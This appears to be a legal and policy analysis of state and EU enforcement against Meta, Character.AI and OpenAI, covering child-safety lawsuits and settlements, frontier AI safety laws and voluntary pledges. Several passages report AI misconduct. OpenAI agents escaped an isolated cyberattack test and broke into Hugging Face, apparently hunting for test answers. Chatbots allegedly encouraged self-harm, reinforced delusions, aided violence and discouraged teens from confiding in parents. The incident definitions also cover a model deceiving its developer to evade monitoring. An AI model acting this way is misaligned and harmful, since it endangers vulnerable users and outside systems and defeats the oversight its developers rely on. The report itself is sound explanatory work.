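A jury heard the deception claim in early 2026. The judge told jurors to count the people under 18 in New Mexico who had used the platforms because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks, or who would have stayed away if they had known. The jury counted 75,000 violations and chose the maximum penalty for each, for a total of $375 million. The number of violations equals about 38% of the 195,453 New Mexicans aged 13 to 17 who used Instagram each month in early 2024.

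The judge in New Mexico's First Judicial District Court decided the nuisance claim without a jury, in *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment* (2026). Meta had compared itself to a factory, arguing that a court may order a polluting factory to stop its emissions but not to close. The judge accepted the comparison and used it against Meta, treating its platforms as the factory and psychological harm and sexual exploitation as pollution that spread to schools, hospitals and the police.

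The judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, most of it for treatment, bringing the total to $942 million. The state had proposed a 15-year programme, but the judge cut it to five years and also reduced the sum because other companies shared the blame. Meta must report on its compliance twice a year, have a person review every report of child sexual exploitation within 48 hours, and stop its chatbots from having romantic or sexual exchanges with minors in the state.

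Meta had expressed surprise that young people did not use chatbots as instructed. The judge found such misuse "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected", a finding useful to any state suing a chatbot company.

He also refused several of the state's requests. He did not restrict autoplay or infinite scroll, partly because he thought restricting them on only one company's platforms would unfairly harm that company. He thought legislators should decide on industry-wide rules. He adopted much of Meta's plan for checking ages, though he called it "far from ideal or sufficient".

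New Mexico won by suing Meta over its own statements and design choices. The New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026) explains that the state deliberately avoided treating Meta as the publisher of users' posts. After the jury's verdict, Meta said it would appeal. The five-year period pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond, so the state may wait a long time for the full benefit of its victory.

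### The August 2026 settlement

Most other states had pursued Meta together since 2023. Their trial began on 18 August 2026 in Oakland, and Meta settled eight days later with 51 attorneys general, including those of the District of Columbia and three territories. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026) puts the payment between $12.2 billion and $17.1 billion. *Attorney General Brown Announces Settlement with Big Tech Giant Meta* (Maryland Attorney General's Office, 2026) calls the settlement one of the largest in state consumer protection apart from the tobacco deals.

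The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) sets out the main terms. For users under 18, Meta must:

- set a default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift;
- block use between midnight and 6am by default;
- stop notifications overnight and during school hours;
- hide the number of likes; and
- remove filters that imitate cosmetic surgery.

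These are mostly clear-cut duties that anyone with a test account can check. Meta must also answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours, and an independent auditor can take concerns directly to the attorneys general. Another term bans misleading statements about safety features, so a future false safety claim by Meta could violate a court order as well as a statute.

The settlement also addresses the New Mexico judge's worry that strict rules for one company may send children to its rivals. If TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube accept similar terms, Meta's daily limit falls to one hour, the night-time block lengthens and Meta pays more. Wilkins notes that the time limit would then last ten years instead of up to five.

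The money is less impressive, at a maximum of about 9% of Meta's 2025 revenue. That is roughly the same share as the FTC's $5 billion penalty in 2019, and Meta can spread it over ten years. Meta's stock rose about 1% on the day, according to Newsday. Minnesota will receive at most $307 million, or about $53 per resident, while the New Mexico judgment is worth about $450 per resident. The settling states accepted much less money per person in return for faster changes and no appeal.

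On the day of the deal, the attorneys general said it still needed a court's approval. Two days later, China Daily's *Meta to pay $18b to settle states' teen safety lawsuit* (2026) reported that a federal judge had approved the main settlement.

### The chatbot cases

| State | Date in 2026 | Defendant | Main allegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | January | Character.AI | Exposed minors to sexual content and encouragement to harm themselves |
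| Florida | 1 June | OpenAI and Sam Altman | Marketed ChatGPT as safe while hiding its dangers |
| Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska, West Virginia | 14 October | OpenAI | Misled the public about ChatGPT's safety and harmed teenagers |
| Texas | 23 October | OpenAI and Sam Altman | Released a chatbot that gives harmful advice and is addictive to children |

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play characters, including some that presented themselves as therapists or doctors. Kentucky alleges that the company designed the chatbots to win children's trust, that its age checks and filters were easy to get around, and that it told families the service was suitable for minors. The complaint cites the suicides of two children, aged 13 and 14. One of them, a girl, mentioned about 50 times that she intended to kill herself, and the service did not alert her parents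 or direct her to help.

Kentucky is suing under its consumer protection and privacy laws, seeking a permanent injunction, civil penalties and the company's profits from the alleged conduct. Character.AI can point out that it announced a ban on open-ended chats for minors in October 2025, before the state sued. That may help it resist an injunction, but it is a weaker defense against penalties for earlier conduct.

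Florida's case rests more heavily on advertising. The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission", its assurances to parents, and Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". It alleges that ChatGPT was unreliable, helped mass shooters, encouraged suicides and collected children's data without parental oversight. A court might treat the line about experts as obvious exaggeration, and ChatGPT has long carried a notice that it can make mistakes. The assurances to parents look like a stronger basis for the case because they are more specific and closer to the statements that cost Meta $375 million.

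Florida also alleges in the complaint that tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use ChatGPT. If a court counted just 20,000 of them as one violation each, the maximum penalty would be $200 million. Florida is seeking to hold Altman personally liable, arguing that he directed the company's safety policies and decided which features to release.

Florida first asked for fairly conventional orders that would stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe and from collecting minors' data without parental consent, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. In September the state went much further, asking the court to bar OpenAI and Altman from developing AI models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors at all, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*.

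The eight states that sued in October each filed in their own courts. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general. The states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable so that people would trust it, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violence. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from confiding in their parents. *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*, from the Arizona Attorney General's Office, presents the suit mainly as one about deception.

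The suits are also about frontier safety. The states accuse OpenAI of creating rogue agents that hacked other companies, and of misleading people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Besides penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT, some of the eight states want to restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

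OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and would keep improving them. It had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, and the incidents in the suits may all predate that version. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, tested the new version and found that some protections did not work as intended.

Texas sued nine days after the eight states did, also in state court under consumer protection law, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

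A court is unlikely to order the limits on model development that Florida and some other states want. In New Mexico, a judge can forbid an activity in advance only if it is highly probable that the activity will cause a nuisance. Other states' rules vary, but experts will dispute how likely a future model is to cause a catastrophe. The judge in the Meta case was also reluctant to put one company at a disadvantage to its rivals.

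A settlement could still include such limits. Colorado's attorney general said the terms Meta accepted went "well beyond what any court has ordered or is likely to order". OpenAI might agree to outside testing of its models to avoid a large penalty in a case mostly about children, and that agreement would make a promise about frontier safety enforceable.

### How courts have treated the defences

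OpenAI will probably argue that the First Amendment protects ChatGPT's answers as speech. Character.AI made this argument when a mother sued it after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech, and let most of the case continue. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court considered the question. Free speech is a weaker defence to a deception claim, because the Constitution does not protect false advertising.

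A second defence is Section 230, a 1996 federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. Courts disagree about how far it covers design. In October 2024, the federal judge in the multistate case against Meta held that it blocked some claims about the platforms' features, but she let the states argue that Meta had misled the public. New Mexico's judge rejected the defence entirely on liability, but Section 230 and the First Amendment were among his reasons for not ordering changes to infinite scroll. Chatbot companies should find Section 230 harder to use than Meta did, because their own models generate the answers.

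OpenAI may also argue that the people harmed were already in crisis. Meta similarly argued that poor mental health has many causes. The judge responded with a rule from injury law, that a defendant is liable for the harm it causes even if the victim was already vulnerable. A state's deception claim may avoid the issue, since New Mexico's jury counted misled users and did not have to decide what had caused each child's illness.

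Federal pre-emption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law, has so far affected remedies more than liability. In New Mexico, the judge concluded that COPPA prevented him from ordering Meta to collect children's data to check their ages. He noted that the FTC's February 2026 policy on age checks did not change the rule and that the agency could withdraw the policy. Florida's complaint against OpenAI disclaims any federal claim, which should make it harder for the company to move the case to federal court.

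President Trump's December 2025 order told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but it said his proposed national framework should not override state laws on child safety. The chatbot suits rely mostly on general consumer protection laws, which are harder to challenge as AI regulation.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI's restrictions on minors were voluntary, and by October 2026 its parent company, Character Technologies, was in bankruptcy. Forty attorneys general, including Kentucky's, filed a notice in the case that month. *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Illinois Attorney General's Office, 2026) says they warned that the restrictions were incomplete and that a future buyer could reverse them.

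The company also holds users' private conversations, including children's, about mental health and relationships. Bankruptcy law gives these conversations some protection. If a company's privacy policy promised customers not to pass on their data, a sale that breaks the policy generally needs a judge's approval after an independent ombudsman has had a chance to review it. No similar procedure exists for a promise to keep children away from a chatbot. A buyer could openly drop that promise, which would make a deception case difficult.

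A court order would be more durable, because it would usually bind a company's successors. Meta had improved its protections for teenagers during New Mexico's case, and the judge barred it from weakening them for five years without the state's agreement or his permission. Kentucky had no such order against Character.AI when the bankruptcy began. The state can probably continue its case, but it would have to claim any money alongside other creditors.

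The same could happen to a frontier developer's safety framework if a rival bought the developer's models out of bankruptcy. SB 53 would apply to a large enough buyer, but that buyer could write its own framework.

### Companion chatbot laws

Some states have stopped relying on general consumer law. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, covers chatbots designed to meet a user's social needs. An operator must:

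- disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it was human;
- have a published procedure for dealing with suicidal users, including referral to a crisis service;
- remind users it knows are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that they are not talking to a person; and
- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for those minors or telling them to engage in sexual conduct.

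Under SB 243, anyone injured by an operator's violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. COPPA gives individuals no right to sue, which is one reason its enforcement has depended so heavily on a few FTC staff. Private suits could make SB 243's simpler duties expensive to ignore. For example, a missing three-hour reminder is easy to prove, and a popular chatbot could miss it millions of times, although each person who sues must still show an injury. Proving whether a company took "reasonable measures" will require expert evidence.

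The duties to minors apply only if the operator knows the user is one, so SB 243 has some of COPPA's weakness.

New York's companion chatbot law took effect in November 2025 and leaves enforcement to the attorney general, who can seek up to $15,000 a day. In October 2026, New York also banned "unsafe" chatbot interactions with children and California enacted 13 child safety bills, according to *AI Agents Child Safety Sparks Laws and Lawsuits* (Mills, 2026). In November 2026, New York's attorney general announced a dedicated AI unit. Permanent staff could pursue routine breaches that would not interest a private firm working for a share of the proceeds.

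## How enforceable are the frontier AI laws and pledges as written?

California's SB 53 lets each large AI developer write its own safety rules and then makes those rules binding. New York and Illinois have copied most of its text. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard because developers of advanced models operate in all three states. The EU instead put the safety duties in the law itself, so the AI Office can act on a risk that a company never promised to control.

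### The four laws side by side

New York passed the RAISE Act in 2025, then replaced most of it with a version closer to California's law. The governor signed the new version on 27 March 2026 (BillSponsor, *New York Senate Bill 8828*, 2026). Illinois followed on 6 July. It was the first state to require a yearly outside audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

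The state terms below come from SB 53, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same | Same | Providers of general-purpose models; extra duties for "systemic risk" models, presumed above 10^25 operations |
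| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
| What they must publish | Safety framework; a report with each new model | Same, with a more detailed framework | Same as California, plus a redacted audit report | Summary of training content |
| What they must report | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Same as New York | Serious incidents "without undue delay" |
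| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general; a financial services office for filings | Attorney general; the emergency management agency for filings | AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Can individuals sue? | Only whistleblowers | No | No | Not under the Act, but they can complain to the AI Office |

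In all three states, smaller frontier developers must also publish a basic report with each new model, report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the main penalty clauses mention only large developers, so a smaller one could break these duties without facing a penalty under the same law.

The state penalties are also small for the companies they are meant to deter. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, 600 times California's $1 million maximum for one violation.

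A state could seek a larger total penalty by proving many violations, as New Mexico did against Meta by counting 75,000 misled users. That will be harder under the frontier laws, because they penalize missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of a framework, and a developer produces a limited number of these. California would have to prove 375 violations at the maximum of $1 million each to match the $375 million that New Mexico's jury awarded.

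Legislators had planned larger penalties. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 lists a late amendment that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. New York also cut its maximums, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

### Bright-line and judgement duties

| Duty | Type | What a company could dispute |
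|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework (all three states) | Bright-line | Whether it covers every required topic |
| Publish a report with each new model (all three states) | Bright-line | Whether an updated model is "substantially modified" |
| File a disclosure statement (New York, Illinois) | Bright-line | Very little |
| Have a yearly outside audit (Illinois) | Bright-line | Whether the auditor is competent and independent |
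| Publish a changed framework within 30 days (all three states) | Bright-line | Whether the change is "material" |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use (all three states) | Bright-line | Whether a summary leaves out too much |
| Report a critical incident (all three states) | Bright-line deadline, judgement trigger | Whether the event counts, and when the company knew |
| Follow its own framework (all three states) | Usually judgement | What the framework means |
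| Make no materially false statement (all three states) | Usually judgement | Whether the statement was misleading, honest and reasonable |
| Publish a summary of training content (EU) | Bright-line | Whether it is detailed enough |
| Report a serious incident (EU) | Judgement | Whether the event is serious, and which delay is "undue" |
| Evaluate the model and reduce systemic risks (EU) | Judgement | Whether the tests and safeguards are good enough |
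| Keep the model adequately secure (EU) | Judgement | What "adequate" requires |

The state laws have more bright-line duties because they mostly require documents. The EU's duties come closer to requiring that a model be safe, but the AI Office will need technical evidence to prove a breach of most of them. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, makes some of these duties more precise. For example, companies that follow the code have two to 15 days to make a first report of a serious incident, depending on the harm.

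The disclosure statement is probably the easiest state duty to enforce. From January 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois without filing one. The statement mainly lists the company's owners, addresses and contact people. The requirement differs from a licence in that neither state can refuse permission because a model is dangerous. After a hearing, the New York office and the Illinois agency can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day without suing. A company that ignored the duty for a year would owe $365,000, less than half the maximum penalty for a single false statement.

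Both states also charge large developers for the cost of running the law, so these offices may avoid the staff shortage that has limited COPPA enforcement. But the money does not automatically pay for more lawyers for the attorneys general, who are the only ones who can seek the million-dollar penalties.

### The ban on false statements

Under SB 53, California does not have to show that a safety framework matters to consumers, which is difficult for the FTC. The law bars frontier developers from making "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bars large developers from making such a statement about whether they are following their frameworks. The ban is not limited to advertising or to statements that customers see, so it could cover a blog post or a letter to a regulator.

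SB 53 writes the FTC's theory of deception into statute and adds a civil penalty for a first breach. In effect, a large developer is in the position Google was in after its Buzz settlement, when its next false statement could bring a civil penalty.

The law also gives developers a defence that they would not have under Section 5. The ban does not apply if a statement "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Both conditions matter. Suppose a developer announced that it had run every test in its framework, when in fact it had skipped one:

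- If the manager who approved the announcement knew about the skipped test, the company did not act in good faith.
- If the manager honestly believed the announcement but had not checked, the company acted in good faith, though a court could find the statement unreasonable.
- If an outside tester had sent the manager a forged result, the company would probably have a complete defence.

The FTC did not have to decide whether Google had meant to mislead Safari users, but California's attorney general will usually have to find out what a developer's staff knew. That means demanding emails and test records, which will make cases slower. However, the exception's second condition stops a company from escaping liability simply because its managers avoided asking questions.

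The word "materially" could be harder to apply. SB 53 does not define it, and the consumer-law test, which is based on customers' choices, fits badly because many of the reports go to state officials, who are not customers. A court might consider whether a statement would have affected how the state assessed the danger, but a developer could argue for a narrower test.

A company can also redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It has to describe what it removed, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. An investigator could therefore compare the two versions if the investigation began within that period.

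### What if a framework is vague?

SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe how the company "approaches" ten topics, including danger thresholds, outside testing and the security of unreleased model weights. It sets no minimum standard for any of them, so each developer decides how much to promise. A developer that promised to "consider appropriate safeguards" would mention the topic but give the attorney general almost nothing to enforce.

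The attorney general could argue that such a document is too thin to comply with the law. The argument would be stronger in New York, where the framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" the same topics. New York's office can also write rules to implement the law, while SB 53 gives no California agency a general power to do so. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices that California still has to make.

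The first public allegation under SB 53 involved ambiguous wording. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it rated "High" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

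OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report it published with the model. OpenAI had concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' opinions that the model lacked this autonomy, but it acknowledged having no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

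The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

The dispute shows how the same ambiguity could help or hurt a company, depending on the charge. If California accused OpenAI of not following its framework, a court might accept any reasonable reading, including OpenAI's. If the state instead accused OpenAI of making a misleading statement, it could invoke the FTC's rule that a company is liable when one reasonable reading of its claim is false. OpenAI would then need the good-faith exception. No court has ruled on whether the FTC's rule applies to SB 53.

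The California Attorney General's Office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation, so outsiders could not tell whether the complaint had got past the first step of enforcement.

Still, the watchdog had found the possible breach within about a week of the release by comparing two of OpenAI's own documents. In the Facebook case, newspapers took more than a year to expose the data collection. SB 53 now requires both kinds of document that the watchdog compared, which is a point in favour of disclosure laws, even ones with small penalties.

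### What if a developer rewrites its framework?

SB 53 allows a developer to weaken its framework. The developer has to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, but the state has no power to reject the justification, so it might be enough to say that competitors have released similar models.

The 30 days also create a gap between changing a rule and publishing the change. A developer could change a rule on Monday, release a model on Tuesday that would have broken the old rule, and publish the change almost a month later. The law does not specify whether the company must follow the published version or the new one during that time. The ban on false statements may apply, because the company's website would still show the old framework, which would no longer be accurate. But the company could argue that it acted reasonably because the law allows 30 days to publish.

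The model report offers some protection. A large developer must publish it no later than the model's release, and it must summarize the steps the developer took to comply with its framework. Our imaginary developer would have to describe those steps on Tuesday, and would struggle to do so honestly without revealing that the rule had changed.

A company has more freedom under the state laws than under EU law to drop a commitment from its framework. The EU requires a provider of a systemic-risk model to reduce the risk whatever its framework says, so deleting a sentence doesn't remove the duty.

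### Incidents that nobody has to report

The three state laws use the same definition of a critical safety incident. It covers:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft of them, that causes death or injury;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has actually happened; and
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

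California's SB 53 does not require developers to report some alarming events. For example, a developer would not have to tell the state if a foreign government stole a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt. The EU's Code of Practice calls for a report within five days when weights are stolen.

The narrow definition was deliberate. The California State Assembly lists an amendment that limited some kinds of critical incident to those that "actually result in harm". According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the law did not cover the hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models.

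In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, though it had lobbied against the bill a year earlier. One expert told Fortune (2026) that tougher rules might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering its competitors. Safety and competitive advantage are both plausible motives. A company that already pays for extensive testing loses little when the law makes its rivals pay for it too.

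New York and Illinois have at least improved on California's reporting deadline. California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from when they know enough to reasonably believe one has happened. European regulators have used a similar test for data breaches. Applying the test still takes judgement, but it makes a slow internal review a weaker excuse for reporting late.

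If a company wrongly decides not to report, an employee may be the only person able to expose it. SB 53 bans retaliation against staff who report certain dangers or violations, and lets them sue. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

California's AI whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a problem would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Legislators also removed contractors from the bill. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises the late changes for narrowing who qualifies. Illinois protects the same group but creates no right to sue, and New York's amended Act has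 no whistleblower section of its own.

### Illinois's outside audits

From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has "substantially complied" with the Illinois rules on frameworks, model reports and truthful statements. The law fixes several weaknesses in the assessments that PwC carried out for Facebook:

- The auditor gets all the material reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents.
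- Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result.
- The auditor must describe any material departure from the rules and assess the company's internal controls.
- The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

The developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict copying or note-taking, which is reasonable unless these limits make the auditor's work impossible.

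The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and the law gives no authority the power to remove a weak one. The attorney general receives a redacted report and may need a formal investigation to see what the company removed.

The audit also does not assess the quality of the framework. A developer with modest promises could pass more easily than one that promised much more and fell slightly short. This could discourage ambitious frameworks, unless customers or insurers learn to compare the promises as well as the audit results.

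### Who will look for violations?

Supporters defend these laws mainly as a way to gather evidence. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Ziosi describes the approach as "trust but verify," in which companies design their own safety practices and government bodies check their claims.

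SB 53 requires companies to send the state a good deal of information but does not give officials an express power to test models. The Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports it receives but can't seek a penalty, though the attorney general can. Hirst and Hossain's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* reports that the attorney general's office planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's AI laws.

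The public may learn little from the incident reports, because SB 53 exempts them from public records requests. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary without company names, but the public may not learn much from that either if only one or two companies report an incident.

The AI Office has stronger powers than any of the states but few people to use them. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect. That is more than three times the 9 to 11 people who worked on COPPA at the FTC, and there are far fewer frontier models than children's apps. But evaluating one frontier model can take a specialist team weeks, and developers may release another before the team finishes.

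The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties to evaluate models, reduce risks, report incidents and keep models secure. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, found the office very cooperative before August, but thinks it now expects companies to have their documents ready.

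The office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and businesses that build on other companies' models, and has appointed a lead scientific adviser. These should help it notice breaches it could not find by reading documents.

A request for information is only an early step toward a penalty. Ireland's largest GDPR cases took a median of more than three years to reach a decision. The AI Office should save time because it doesn't have to wait for a lead authority, but companies can still challenge its decisions in court. The requests may still have an early effect, because a company without a written risk assessment must then write one or admit that it has none.

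### The 2023 White House pledges

No statute directly requires AI companies to keep the eight promises they made to the White House. The promises may also be temporary. Wang and colleagues note that the companies said they intended to follow them until regulations covering the same issues came into force. SB 53 and the EU AI Act now cover safety testing, public reporting and the security of model weights, so a company could argue that those promises have lapsed. A regulator could answer that the new laws only partly cover the same issues.

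Some of the promises are also almost impossible to break. For example, the companies promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams, and almost any company with such a team could claim to have done that.

Wang and colleagues tried to make even the vague promises testable, and took the wording of their 30 indicators directly from the commitments. They collected the companies' documents by hand and used an AI search tool to find more. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analyses, partly so that each company controlled the evidence about itself.

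The average score was only 53%, but the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places, each with at least 60%. They were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Companies that signed early also tended to score higher. Both groups are mostly larger developers that had more staff and more time to write public reports, so their higher scores do not show that joining the forum or signing early made them safer.

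The 16 companies together earned about eight of a possible 48 points on the study's three questions about model weights. This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the companies that scored zero mostly use other developers' models and have few weights of their own to protect. Also, only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, included a promise to publish anything.

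The yes-or-no scoring also hides differences in quality. A company with a serious programme to catch insider threats would earn the same point as one with a minimal programme, if both described their programmes adequately. The study therefore measures disclosure more than compliance.

The paper's evidence ends in December 2024, before most of the current safety rules existed. SB 53 now requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased model weights, so scores on that question would probably be higher today. But companies can redact the details, and a better description would not prove that the weights were safer. Some promises have also weakened since then, including Anthropic's former commitment to pause.

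### The Seoul commitments and SaferAI's scores

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more specific promise to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each also promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them.

The promise to publish a framework by a set date is easy to check. It is much harder to tell whether a company would stop, because each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them. The *International AI Safety Report* counted only 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, so at least four of the original 16 did neither that year. A company that did neither could still have met the deadline by publishing in 2024.

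SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company finds, measures and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best existing practices from all 12 would have scored 52%.

Most frameworks did not quantify how much risk the company would accept or clearly state which capabilities would make it pause development. A state would struggle to prove that a company should have paused if its framework doesn't say when it must.

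SaferAI's scores have the opposite limitation from those of Wang and colleagues. They measure the quality of a company's promises, so a company could score well while ignoring its framework, or score badly while taking great care in practice. The scores also go out of date quickly. For example, The Next Web reported that OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules after the incidents of summer 2026.

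### The 2026 White House Accord

The accord gives companies until 31 December 2026 to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Companies could therefore hire auditors a month before there are standards for the controls those auditors are supposed to check.

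The accord provides no penalty for a company that misses the first deadline. Public embarrassment and the loss of the administration's goodwill may be enough to make companies hire an auditor, since signing a contract is easy. They are less likely to make a company delay a valuable model if the auditor later recommends it.

A developer could make the promise enforceable by copying it into its safety framework. Under SB 53, it would then have to keep the promise or publicly change the framework, and California could seek up to $1 million if it did neither. This gives a cautious company a reason to leave the promise out. Illinois will limit that choice in 2028, when its own audit requirement takes effect.

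## What does California's case against OpenAI test?

California's case against OpenAI tests whether an authority can punish an AI company for poor internal safety practices when no statute sets a standard for them. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November 2026 over a hack that OpenAI's AI agents carried out. California has a law written for frontier AI developers, but Bonta relied on two much older laws. He sued under public nuisance law and the Unfair Competition Law, the state's general statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. No court has ruled on his allegations.

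### From the hack to the lawsuit

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, according to City & State PA (2026). Agents running on the models were supposed to stay in an isolated test environment, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face.

Hugging Face logged about 17,600 actions by the attackers, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). California alleges that roughly 700 agents took part. Hugging Face thinks the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. It found that they accessed five customer datasets but did not affect its other customer-facing models, datasets or applications, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

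| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces the incident |
| August | Fifteen attorneys general write to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a report on the causes and its fixes |
| September | Bonta announces a formal investigation |
| 30 September | Bonta serves a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence |
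| 16 November | Bonta sues |

California did not sign the August letter. The 15 signatories, including Pennsylvania, Texas and Florida, told OpenAI to preserve its records, protect employees who reported wrongdoing, and stop the kind of testing that led to the hack until it could show the tests were safe. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* adds that the states thought OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. Six of the signatories sued OpenAI in October, mainly over harm to ChatGPT's users, and Florida had already sued.

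Bonta sued about four months after the hack and less than seven weeks after serving the subpoena. That is very fast for privacy enforcement, though winning a lawsuit takes much longer than filing one. He also didn't have to discover the hack, because Hugging Face had noticed it and OpenAI had announced it.

### The claim that OpenAI misled the public

The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, fraudulent, and unfair business practices, and the state needs to prove only one of the three. A practice is unlawful if it breaks some other law. It is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the state can't name anyone who relied on the deception or lost money. Courts disagree on how to define an unfair practice, but one common test weighs the practice's harm against its usefulness.

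Bonta's case depends heavily on comparing OpenAI's assurances with its conduct. This table sets out his allegations. The last row comes from Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), and the others come from the California Attorney General's complaint.

| OpenAI's assurance | What California alleges |
|---|---|
| It monitored its models robustly | It ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped |
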